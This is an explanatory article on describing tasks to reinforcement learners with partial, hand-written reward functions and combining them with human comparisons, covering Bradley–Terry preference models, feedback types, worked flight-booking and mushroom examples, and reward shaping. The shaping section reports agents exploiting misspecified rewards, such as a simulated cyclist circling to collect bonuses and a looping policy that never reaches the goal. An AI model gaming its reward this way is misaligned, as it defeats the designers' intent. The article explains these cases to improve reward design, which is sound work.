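# Describing a task to a learning system with a partial reward function, and combining the description with judgements of behaviour

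## What it means to describe a task with a partial reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number, and a reward function is the rule for calculating it from what the system has done. Games come with such a rule because they keep score, but most of what people want from a machine, such as a well-cleaned kitchen or considerate driving, has no ready formula. A person can supply the rule in two broad ways. They can judge particular pieces of the system's behaviour and have an algorithm find a reward function that fits the judgements. Or they can write down what matters in the task as a whole, as far as they can think of it, such as reaching the target and preferring dirt to grass. A rule written this way is a partial reward function, which covers some of what the person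 cares about and leaves out or misstates the rest.

Engineers often combine a partial reward function with judgements of behaviour. Most of the theory comes from robotics and control, though written rules and rubrics serve much the same purpose as a partial reward function in training language models.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the learning system, or agent, is in a state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) use the example of a robot that has to cross a patchwork of grass and dirt to reach a target. In their simplified version the ground is a grid, the state is the robot's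 position, and each action moves the robot one step north, south, east or west.

The sequence of states and actions from start to finish is a trajectory, and it is the usual unit of behaviour that people judge. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the return of a trajectory τ as

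R(τ) = Σ γʰ R(s_h, a_h)

where h counts the steps and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ below 1, later rewards count for less. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions: one action for each state, or a set of probabilities over actions. Training searches for a policy whose expected return is as high as possible, and the reward function is the only part of this machinery that carries anybody's wishes.

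Writing a reward for every possible state by hand would be hopeless, so people write it over features instead. A feature is a measurable property of behaviour, such as the number of grass squares crossed or the price of a ticket. The commonest form is a weighted sum:

r(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + … + w_Kφ_K(τ)

Each φ is a feature, and each w is the reward for one unit of that feature. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume this form throughout, and later papers have kept it. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses it for the rewards that people design for robots, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes reward learning as narrowing a region in the space of possible weights.

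Multiplying every weight in a weighted sum by the same positive number does not change which behaviour is best, so the weights express exchange rates between features, such as how much grass is worth a shorter route. A feature that the writer never mentions has a weight of zero, which has the same effect as declaring that the feature does not matter.

The true reward is the reward function that would fully express what the person wants, and nobody can observe it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes the designer as knowing it only implicitly. This seems about right, since people recognise an outcome they dislike much more easily than they list all such outcomes in advance. A proxy reward is any reward used in place of the true reward during training. *Residual Reward Models* keeps the term for rewards that a human designed, whereas *Consequentialist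 Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also counts a neural network fitted to people's choices. The wider sense is reasonable, since a learned reward can be wrong too, but it defines a proxy by its role, whereas a partial reward function is specifically something that a person wrote.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

A reward model is a function, nowadays nearly always a neural network, that an algorithm fits to human feedback so that it predicts reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled up the standard method to Atari games and simulated robots. The method is a loop in which the agent acts and the software cuts short clips from its behaviour, one to two seconds long in the paper's experiments. A person watches two clips and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared, in which case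 the software discards the answer. The algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit all the remaining answers so far, and the agent continues training against the adjusted model. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison and gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour.

To fit a reward model to answers like these, one needs an assumption about how reward produces preferences. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

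P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

The left side is the probability that the person prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂, which depends only on the difference between their returns. If the returns are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% when τ₁'s return is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and 98% when it is higher by 4. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

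To fit the reward model, the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the total penalty across all comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer. It is about 0.13 if the model gave the chosen clip a probability of 88%, and about 2.1 if it gave that clip 12%. Reducing the total raises the predicted reward of whatever people preferred. Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change the predictions, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies.

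People are not equally reliable. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) allows for this with a rationality parameter, β, that multiplies the rewards before they enter the formula. With a gap of 2 again, the person picks the better trajectory 88% of the time when β is 1, 73% when β is 0.5, and half the time when β is 0. As β grows without limit, each answer becomes a hard constraint that one return must be at least as high as the other. Christiano and colleagues separately assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people still make occasional mistakes when the difference is obvious. This caps the predicted probability of picking the better trajectory at 95%.

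The model is a convenience, and there is evidence against it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites work from 2022 on how people compare clips. Differences in regret, meaning how much reward the behaviour loses against the best possible behaviour, predicted people's answers better than differences in summed reward. This is plausible, because a clip that ends with the robot one step from the target may have earned nothing yet and still look excellent. Kaufmann and colleagues raise a different worry, that the algorithm fits the reward model to rank pairs of trajectories, but an agent then uses it to find new behaviour, which is harder and may lead to a worse policy. Most methods for learning from preferences have both problems.

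### Evaluating, instructing and describing

Comparison is one of many kinds of feedback. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, illustrate three others with a household robot that has to learn where to recharge itself. "Great job" is evaluative, because it judges what the robot did. "You should have gone to the living room" is imperative, because it names something better the robot could have done. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" is descriptive, because it says something about the person's preferences. In their mathematics, praise applies to all the features that the robot's trajectory happened to have, while a description applies directly to the features it names.

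Kaufmann and colleagues use nearly the same division. They sort feedback by six attributes, including how many pieces of behaviour the person judges at once, whether the person is giving feedback deliberately, and the person's intent. The intent of deliberate feedback may be evaluative, instructive or descriptive. They use a separate label, "literal", for reactions that aren't meant to teach, such as a grimace at a clumsy robot. Evaluation and instruction generally apply to a particular piece of behaviour. They observe that descriptive feedback often applies to the whole task, and give a partial reward function as an example.

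They call these functions "proxy rewards" in their catalogue of feedback classes, and define them as partial or inaccurate reward functions that convey information about the task but may not lead to the best behaviour. This feedback is explicit and descriptive, and concerns features rather than raw behaviour. It usually applies to many instances and gives what they call global direction for the entire task. They also count it as a primary class, meaning that an algorithm could learn a reward model from it alone, whereas labels that only mark which part of an image was important can only supplement other feedback.

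Kaufmann and colleagues also require that the person has been watching the agent, which fits oddly with their other conditions. They admit proxy rewards only when the feedback is interactive, so that it fills gaps in an initial description. Their main example is *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), in which an engineer writes a reward function for a self-driving car that works in some representative traffic scenes, meets a scene where it produces bad driving, revises it, and carries on. The survey excludes a reward function that somebody writes before the agent's first move and never revises.

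The condition follows only from the survey's scope, which is feedback that people give online while the agent learns. An engineer's first draft and fifth revision are the same kind of object and can go wrong in the same ways. A task-level description is therefore feedback about what matters across the whole task rather than about one particular piece of behaviour, whether or not the person has seen any behaviour yet.

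Other researchers use "descriptive" differently. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call descriptive feedback "a weakly defined term in the literature" and define it in terms of features. They include rules, principles, constraints and subgoals. They also treat it as a complement to other feedback, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues allow a proxy reward to be used on its own.

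A year later, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) narrowed the idea further in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, because they needed a version that a computer could simulate. They defined descriptive feedback as a score for a set of features, along the lines of "state-action pairs like these are good". To produce it, they grouped similar state-action pairs into 10,000 clusters per dataset, averaged the reward in each cluster, and trained a reward model to predict that average for a typical member. They also defined a comparative version, which identifies the better of two clusters.

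That is very different from a person writing down three weights. The cluster scores come from the environment's own reward function, they cover the range of behaviour in the data, and no feature is missing because somebody forgot it. Results for descriptive feedback in this sense are evidence about labelled regions of behaviour, but little evidence for or against partial reward functions.

### Task or instance, feature or raw behaviour

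Part of the confusion comes from the word "instance", which Kaufmann and colleagues and the 2024 framework both use as the opposite of "feature". In their usage, feedback is at the instance level if it concerns a recording or an action itself, and at the feature level if it concerns some property of it. Whether a person is talking about one occasion or about the task in general is a separate question. When contrasted with a task-level description, instance-level feedback is a judgement, correction or comparison of particular pieces of behaviour that the person has seen, and it may well mention features.

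Three of the four combinations use lightly reworded material from Metz and colleagues' running example, a household robot. The demonstration comes from the 2025 paper.

| | About features | About raw behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **About the whole task** | "Always use the special cleaner on wooden surfaces like these." | A person demonstrates how to do the job, without reference to anything the robot has done. |
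| **About a particular instance** | "I like where you put the pillows much better than last time." | "I give that action 3 out of 5." |

Demonstrations fit their category least well. Metz and colleagues define a demonstration as feedback on the entire space of trajectories, because it does not respond to any particular one. But a demonstration is still a single trajectory, and the learner has to guess which of its properties mattered, so whether it counts as a description of the task is partly a matter of taste.

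In Kaufmann and colleagues' catalogue, neither distinction determines the other. One of their classes is the feature trace, in which a person guides a robot through a movement that brings it steadily closer to, say, a delicate object, so that the robot can learn what "closeness" is. They class the intent as descriptive, though the feedback is a single raw stretch of movement. Critique and comparison are evaluative and may concern features or recordings.

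A partial reward function belongs in the top left cell and a standard comparison of two clips in the bottom right, so an experiment that tests one against the other changes two things at once. If the learner learns faster from the written function, the reason may be that the function applies to the whole task, or that it names features the learner would otherwise have to find.

### A flight buyer who leaves something out

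A program that shops for flights, adapted from an example by Mindermann and colleagues, illustrates the arithmetic of a partial reward function. Choosing a flight is a single decision, so each flight is a complete one-step trajectory, and its reward is also its return.

The buyer cares about three features. Each dollar of the price counts −1, each stop counts −5, and a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg) counts −3. Because each dollar counts −1, she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a red-eye. These are her true weights, but neither she nor anyone else has written them down.

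She first writes down only the price, at −1 per dollar, and tries the program on two daytime flights. One costs $7 and is nonstop, and the other costs $6 and has one stop. The program picks the $6 flight. She sees that she left out stops, so she adds −5 per stop. Now the nonstop scores −7 and the other flight −11, so the program picks the nonstop. That is the flight she wants, and she considers the job done.

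Some time later the program has to choose between two nonstop flights, a red-eye at $6 and a daytime flight at $8.

| Flight | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| **While she is checking** | | |
| $7, nonstop, daytime | −7 | −7 |
| $6, one stop, daytime | −11 | −11 |
| **Later** | | |
| $6, nonstop, red-eye | −6 | −9 |
| $8, nonstop, daytime | −8 | −8 |

The written reward is −6 for the red-eye and −8 for the alternative, so the program buys the red-eye. The red-eye's true reward is −9, which is worse than the alternative's −8, because the buyer saves $2 but gets a night she would have paid $3 to avoid. Her regret is therefore 1.

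The program maximised exactly the reward she wrote, which was correct on everything it mentioned. Her test could not have revealed that she had left out red-eyes, because neither flight she looked at was one, so the written and true rewards agreed on both. The test was also a weak check on the penalty for stops, which she did include. Any penalty above $1 per stop would have made the program choose the nonstop, so she would have been just as satisfied if she had written −2 where she meant −5. She would not have noticed that mistake until a one-stop flight was $3 or $4 cheaper than the nonstop.

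Suppose instead that somebody had shown her the red-eye and the daytime flight and asked which she preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β at 1, her true reward gives a 73% chance that she picks the daytime flight, while her written reward gives only 12%. Answers that the written reward makes unlikely, such as choosing the daytime flight here, make it possible to correct that reward with preferences. A program that treated her two weights as evidence about what she wants, rather than as the definition of it, would have had some reason to hold off on choosing the first red-eye it found.

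## When a description teaches more than judgements of behaviour, and when it teaches less

The flight buyer who forgot about red-eyes could fix the omission by writing a penalty for them. She could also choose between a red-eye and a daytime flight, and let the program work out what her choice implies. The program often learns more from the penalty, because it applies to every flight, but how much more depends on how precisely she states it and on what the program already knows.

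### What one weight settles and what one preference settles

Suppose every flight costs $6, $7, $8 or $9, has one stop or none, and is either a daytime or an overnight flight. That makes 16 possible flights and 120 pairs. The program has the traveller's true weights for price and stops (−1 per dollar, −5 per stop), but no information about whether she likes or dislikes overnight flights. It can rank the 56 pairs in which both flights are overnight or both are daytime. Ranking the other 64 requires her weight for overnight flights.

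| What the buyer tells the program | Pairs settled, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| She writes that a red-eye counts −3 | 64 (four are ties) |
| She picks an $8 daytime nonstop over a $6 red-eye nonstop | 47 |
| She writes that she dislikes red-eyes, with no number | 36 |

Her choice shows that avoiding a red-eye is worth more than $2 to her. This tells the program which flight she would prefer in every pair where the daytime flight is at most $2 worse, counting each stop as $5. Being told only that she dislikes red-eyes would settle just the pairs where the daytime flight is no worse at all. One well-chosen comparison therefore teaches the program more than a vague description, but less than the exact weight. The comparison teaches this much only because the program already has a list of features and good weights for price and stops. Without features to generalise over, the same choice would settle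 one pair out of 120.

Judgements and descriptions also go wrong in different ways. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the buyer has only a 73% chance of making that choice. If she picks the red-eye by mistake, a program that treats her answer as certain will rank five pairs the wrong way round. If she forgets to mention red-eyes in her description, 11 pairs will be wrong. A later comparison may well reveal the mistaken choice, but repeating the same description will never reveal what she left out.

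Information theory gives a more general measure. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, select the comparisons that a robot shows to a person by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights w:

information = Ent(w) − E[Ent(w | answer)]

Ent is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and E is the average over the answers the person might give. A choice between two options yields one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand and the person never errs, and less otherwise. If the answer is right 88% of the time, the yield falls to about 0.47 bits, and at 73% it falls to about 0.16.

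Stating a weight also gives only limited information. With six features and five possible values for each weight, there are 15,625 possible reward functions. Stating one weight leaves 3,125 of them, a gain of 2.3 bits. That is as much information as between two and three perfect comparisons, or about fifteen comparisons as close as the buyer's. A description's advantage in bits is therefore modest when comparisons are easy and large when they are close.

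### Which part of the behaviour earned the judgement

A comparison also doesn't show why the person preferred one option. If the red-eye had also had a stop, the buyer's choice could have been about the overnight timing or the stop. With two clips of fifty steps each, the algorithm has to work out from one answer how much each of the hundred steps mattered. This is the credit assignment problem, and a written reward function largely avoids it by assigning a reward to each step and each feature directly.

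One remedy is to ask for the reason along with the choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) had people compare mushrooms and describe which features mattered to the choice. Their algorithm assumes that any feature the person left out was irrelevant to that comparison. It creates new comparisons by swapping the values of those features between the two mushrooms and keeping the person's answer. If the person names one of six features, this can turn a single answer into 32 comparisons.

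In simulations with perfect answers, this extra information led to an accurate reward from fewer comparisons, especially when only a few features mattered. But the 31 additional comparisons rest on the assumption that the person doesn't care about the features they left out. If they care about a feature but forget to name it, as the flight buyer did with red-eyes, these comparisons become misleading data.

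### Instructions for the next choice, descriptions for later ones

The value of a general statement also depends on how long the system will act alone. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, studied this with a contextual bandit, a problem in which the options vary from one decision to the next but no decision affects later ones. In their task, a guide advises a tourist who is picking mushrooms. There are nine kinds, each green, red or blue and either spotted, solid or striped. Green is worth 2, blue −2, spotted 1, striped −1, and red and solid 0. Each patch holds three different kinds, which gives 84 possible patches, and the tourist picks one mushroom per patch. The guide knows the values but sees only the first patch, and may say only one thing.

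That one thing can be an instruction, which names a kind of mushroom to take. The tourist takes it wherever it grows and picks at random elsewhere. Or it can be a description, which gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2". The tourist then favours whatever looks best on that information alone. The number of patches is the horizon, H, and it stands for autonomy, because the tourist visits every patch after the first without the guide. The guide tends to choose whatever scores highest on

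U = (1/H) U_present + (1 − 1/H) U_future

where U_present is the expected reward in the visible patch and U_future is the average over all the patches that might come later.

Take a first patch with a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). "Take the spotted red one" earns 1 immediately. Later on, that kind grows in only 28 of the 84 patches, and with random picks in the others the average is 0.25. "Green is 2" is no use in the first patch, where a random pick earns −0.67 on average. But 63 of the 84 patches contain green together with another colour, and the average in later patches is about 1.28. These are the expected totals:

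| Patches visited | "Take the spotted red one" | "Green is 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 3.25 | 10.83 |

The full simulations, which covered every first patch, followed the same pattern. At a horizon of one, guides limited to instructions earned 1.75 on average, the highest possible score. Guides limited to descriptions came close, because with only three mushrooms visible, a single feature often identifies the best one. With five visible, instructions had a larger advantage. In an earlier paper by the same group, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), simulated guides who could use either form used only descriptions once the horizon exceeded two.

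People behaved much as the theory predicts. Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online, kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks, and had each advise 28 tourists. Participants favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch, and descriptions for those visiting two or four. However, the experimenters had taught them the value of every feature, tested them on it, and let them reopen the list with a click. The result is therefore about how people communicate values they know exactly, which is easier than working out what one wants.

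This result also needs care when applied to judgements of behaviour. An instruction resembles a judgement because it identifies one mushroom as the best of the three on view, but the simulated tourist took it literally and learned nothing from it about colour or texture. A second learner inferred which values would have led a guide to give the message. On the participants' own messages, this learner earned 0.42 more per future patch from instructions than the literal one did, and 0.07 less from descriptions. Much of the apparent advantage of descriptions therefore came from using a learner that didn't generalise from examples.

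Learners can also generalise too far from advice. In the group's earlier simulations, some learners assumed that the guide was considering many future patches when it was considering only the present one. They did worse than a learner that took the advice literally. A system that treats "not that one" as a permanent rule makes the same mistake.

### Situations that nobody has seen

A person can describe something that hasn't happened. The guide can warn about a poisonous mushroom that the tourist has never seen, and the flight buyer can penalise red-eyes before the program finds one. A comparison needs two pieces of behaviour to look at, and these may be hard to produce with a robot. Merker and colleagues showed their participants simulated movements because a real arm can't safely carry out arbitrary ones. With a safety filter, the participants would have seen only acceptable behaviour,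 and a reward model trained on that may score bad behaviour too highly.

A description covers an unforeseen situation only if its features capture what matters there. For example, a written price penalty gives a definite score to a flight with an eleven-hour overnight wait, but the wait doesn't affect the score. The buyer would have objected at once if she had seen that flight next to another one. A reward model trained on comparisons can also fail in unforeseen situations, because it has to extrapolate from the behaviour that people judged. Descriptions are therefore better for rare events that the person can name in advance, while judgements are better for problems that she would notice only on sight.

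### Simulated descriptions against simulated comparisons

Metz and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest experimental comparison. They simulated six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between two descriptions. What they called descriptive feedback was a score for each cluster of similar state-action pairs. The ten environments included six simulated bodies learning to move, three driving tasks and a robot arm. Most kinds of feedback used 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, taken from agents at different stages of training, while descriptions used 10,000 clusters. They trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, then trained a new agent on each reward model and measured how much true reward the agent earned.

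The two descriptive kinds generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did better in a swimming task. When the researchers added random errors to the feedback, descriptions were the most stable. The errors badly hurt agents trained on descriptions in only one of the six movement environments, again the swimming task. The paper presents this as a challenge to the common view that comparisons are the best kind of feedback, and it does challenge that view for feedback of this quality.

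The experiment is much weaker evidence about what a person could write. The 10,000 segments contain up to 500,000 steps, which were grouped into clusters of about 50, and the true rewards in each cluster were averaged. The descriptions were thus a compressed copy of the true reward function across all the data, while each comparison gave only one bit about two whole segments. Descriptions also scored single steps, so the reward model didn't have to work out which steps made one segment better than another. Any learner should do better with labels like these.

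The noise test also favoured descriptions. It gave each cluster's score its own random error, and independent errors tend to cancel out when a network fits thousands of scores together. People who write reward functions make systematic errors instead. If they forget a feature, every score that involves it is off in the same direction, and fitting more of those scores doesn't help.

When the researchers cut the number of labels, comparisons still worked relatively well, but descriptions worked noticeably worse. They warn against concluding much from this, because they deleted clusters at random instead of computing fewer, broader ones, which left gaps in coverage. A reward function with three weights has no such gaps, so the result isn't strong evidence against partial reward functions either. The researchers also acknowledge that collecting this kind of feedback from people would be difficult.

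### What people find easy to say

Each comparison takes only seconds, and the person making it doesn't have to know what a feature or a weight is. But the number of labels can understate the work. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) points out that, for the same number of labels, people giving comparisons have to assess twice as many trajectories as people giving ratings. Writing weights takes few statements, but the writer has to know which features exist, what units they are measured in, and how much of one feature is worth a given amount of another.

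*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) tested how well ordinary people manage each approach. Its 37 participants, none of them programmers, built personal filters for YouTube comments on gun control. Each first labelled 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", and the researchers used these labels to judge that person's filters. Participants then had 15 minutes with each of three methods, in random order: labelling more comments picked out by an algorithm, writing rules based on phrases, and writing a prompt telling a GPT-4 model what to remove.

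Prompts generally produced better filters sooner than labelling or rules did, mostly because they caught more of the unwanted comments at similar precision. But participants found labelling easiest when they had clear intuitions and no clear definition, rules easiest for specific topics, and prompts easiest when their wishes were general and fairly well defined. All three methods were hard to refine, and performance with prompts often levelled off within five minutes. The prompt tool encouraged people to include examples, and some participants pasted in comments that their filter had misclassified, so their prompts mixed description with judgement.

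This is probably the most relevant human evidence, since participants were expressing their own preferences, although they were sorting comments and not training an agent. It has two weaknesses. The learner changed along with the feedback, because the labels trained a simple statistical classifier while the prompts went to a large language model that already contained a great deal of information about insults and politics. Participants had also judged 100 comments before writing anything, and people who write a description before seeing any examples may do worse.

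Peng and colleagues measured effort more directly, with 36 people in three groups of 12. Everyone answered 30 questions about pairs of mushrooms, using reward functions that the researchers supplied. The first group only compared the mushrooms. The second also said which mushroom was better on each feature, and found the task harder and slower than the first group did. The third did all of this and also described in words what mattered, yet reported no more difficulty than the first. The researchers conclude that free description feels more natural than going through every feature. But it would be strange if extra work made a task easier, and with 12 people per group, the difference may come from who was in each group. The finding about learning is more convincing, because real answers gave the same pattern as simulated ones.

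In two studies from 2026, the robot provided the description by naming the feature it was unsure about. The studies address the problem that behaviour alone can't distinguish indifference from inattention. If someone shows a robot how to carry coffee and passes a laptop at varying distances, perhaps the distance doesn't matter to them, or perhaps they were busy keeping the cup upright. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people guided a real arm through extra demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or after the robot had named the neglected feature. Naming the feature raised the learned reward's score by 0.021, on a scale normalised by the range of true rewards. The score fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people had watched the robot. The effects are small, but watching the robot's behaviour was no better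 than having no guidance.

The later study, *Asking Smarter Questions*, did the same with comparisons, again with 12 people. Telling them which feature to attend to improved the learned reward and lowered their reported workload, though they showed no significant overall preference for it. Some disliked the narrow focus, and one wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature relative to the others. The simulations support that complaint. When only one feature had been unclear, answers about that feature alone improved the result over the first few questions and then made it worse, because they carried no information about trade-offs. "I dislike red-eyes" also lacks that information. To learn how much the buyer would pay to avoid a red-eye, the program needs either a number or a choice in which the buyer gives something up.

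None of these studies compares a person's own numerical reward function with the same person's judgements of behaviour, using the same learner for both. The conditions below are therefore partly inferred from simulations and related tasks.

| | A description is likely to teach more | Judgements are likely to teach more |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy** | The system will make many choices alone. | Only the next few choices matter, or the person can check each one. |
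| **Knowledge** | The person can name what matters and put rough exchange rates on it. | The person recognises a good result but can't define it. |
| **Features** | A few features matter, and the system can measure them. | Something important has no measurable feature yet. |
| **Examples** | The behaviour is rare, dangerous or hard to produce. | The behaviour is safe and cheap to show. |
| **Likely errors** | Comparisons are close, so people often slip. | The writer is likely to forget something that would be obvious on sight. |

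## Writing a partial reward function

Most reward functions are designed by trial and error. An engineer writes one, trains an agent, and changes a number if the result is bad. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a more orderly procedure for people who aren't experts. It starts with the person listing everything they want from the task and asking why each item matters. For a car trip, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both matter because delays take time, so a single objective, minimising time, replaces them. Avoiding tolls and choosing fuel-efficient routes both reduce cost, so they can be combined in the same way. Rewarding outcomes instead of methods is safer, because a penalty for construction zones would still apply when the road through one was the fastest.

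Each outcome then needs a feature that the system can measure. Time and cost are easy to measure, but passenger comfort is harder. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) considers asking passengers to rate each ride, but such ratings are biased and a survey after every trip is a nuisance. Repeat use of the service might be a better measure. When an outcome has no good measure, Shi and Knox advise splitting it into more concrete parts. If the system can't observe a feature during training, they use one of its causes instead.

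Features can also overlap, as when a collision penalty and a penalty for repair bills both count the same dent. Shi and Knox prune the list with a diagram of causes, in which a feature can be removed if the list already accounts for everything that causes it. This requires somebody to know the causes, and a weighted sum of the remaining features may not fully replace the one removed. For example, fuel use depends on distance and speed, but no fixed weights on distance and speed will reproduce it exactly.

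The writer also has to decide when to give the reward. A sparse reward depends only on the result, such as 1 when a robot reaches its target and 0 otherwise. It is easy to get right, but an agent that starts by moving at random may never reach the target and so never learn anything. A dense reward also rewards progress, which is harder to define than success. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a self-driving car for the fraction of the route it covers. A car that always stops halfway would then score the same as one that completes half its trips and never sets out on the others, though most passengers would much prefer the second car.

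### Setting the weights

The easiest way to find a weight is to ask what the person would give up. Suppose a stop bothers the flight buyer as much as losing $5, but she knows only that avoiding one is worth between nothing and $12 to her. When asked whether she would pay $6 more for a nonstop flight, she says no. She then says she would pay $3 more, and $4.50 more, but not $5.25. After these four answers, the weight must lie between −4.50 and −5.25, and she hasn't had to come up with a number herself.

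Shi and Knox extend this to any number of features. With n features there are n − 1 exchange rates to find. An algorithm constructs each pair of options so that the answer rules out roughly half of the remaining region of possible weights. The number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of features. They prove this growth rate but don't test the method on people, and the proof assumes correct answers. The buyer has a 12% chance of answering the $3 question wrongly under the Bradley–Terry model with β at 1. That error would leave a range of $0 to $3, and no later question could recover the correct value of $5.

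Risks need a different question, because nobody can say offhand how many minutes of travel time a crash is worth. Knox and colleagues compare three outcomes: a completed trip, a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. The writer decides what chance of success, p, would make driving exactly as good as staying parked, and the weights then have to satisfy

G(parked) = p · G(completed) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

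where G is the return. If a completed trip earns 100 and staying parked earns 0, a crash penalty of 100 means accepting one crash for every completed trip. Accepting one in a million requires a penalty of about 100 million.

Few engineers seem to have done this calculation. Knox and colleagues checked nine published reward functions for driving, one of them for a racing game, and seven gave a higher return to the crash than to staying parked. Under even the most cautious of the nine, a driver could crash 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds and still be acceptable. They suggest expressing every feature in money where possible, because features in the same unit don't need weights. Governments already do this for some of the hardest cases. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

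The writer also has to fix the overall scale of the weights if the function will be combined with preferences. If the buyer expresses her weights in cents instead of dollars, a gap of 1 between two flights becomes a gap of 100. With β unchanged, the Bradley–Terry model's predicted probability that she picks the better flight rises from 73% to almost 100%. *Residual Reward Models* standardises each written reward before adding a learned correction, because the correction is limited to between −1 and 1. The zero point also matters when the agent can affect how long the task lasts. A robot that loses 1 per step has a reason to finish quickly, but if the engineer adds 2 to every step, the robot gains 1 per step and has a reason to take longer.

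### Recording the situations the writer had in mind

The flight buyer's reward function has no weight for red-eyes. This omission is some evidence that she doesn't mind them if she wrote the function with several red-eyes in front of her, but no evidence if she had looked only at daytime flights. The function is the same in both cases, so a program can tell them apart only if she recorded which flights she was looking at. Any method that treats a written reward as evidence about the true one depends on this record. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each environment, so it is known which environment each function was written for.

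The record should also include the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end the task, since the same weights can favour different behaviour when these change. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one gave all these details along with the reward function. They had to get the missing details by writing to the researchers.

### Rewards that only speed up learning

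The buyer's penalty for stops describes part of what she wants, but a bonus for heading towards a target is usually a hint about how to get there. Engineers call this kind of bonus a shaping reward. An agent may keep collecting these bonuses and never finish the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

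Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a potential, Φ(s), which is a rough score for how promising the state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an additional reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor.

Take three states: A, B and a goal. From A the agent can only move to B. From B it can move to the goal, which pays 10 and ends the task, or go back to A. Nothing else pays, and γ is 0.9. An engineer who wants to encourage progress might add a bonus of 3 for every arrival at B. With potential-based shaping, the engineer would instead give B a potential of 3, and A and the goal 0. Arriving at B then earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7, and leaving B costs 3 in either direction. These are the discounted returns from A:

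| Route | Task reward alone | Bonus of 3 at B | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, goal | 9.00 | 12.00 | 9.00 |
| A, B, A, B, goal | 7.29 | 12.72 | 7.29 |
| A, B, A, B, and so on forever | 0 | 15.79 | 0 |

With the simple bonus, the best policy is never to reach the goal. Potential-based shaping leaves every return as it was, because the penalty for leaving B comes one step later and is discounted to 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which cancels the gain from arriving. The same cancellation happens at every state along any route. If the end state has a potential of zero, only the starting state's potential remains, and it shifts the returns of all routes from that start by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from rescaling, any other added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

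A good potential is an estimate of how much reward the agent can still earn. In the example, the exact values are 9 at A and 10 at B. With these as potentials, both moves on the direct route earn 0 and going back from B to A earns −1.9, so the agent learns of its mistake immediately. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that starts with the potentials as its value estimates. The shaping therefore affects how the agent learns but adds nothing to the definition of the task.

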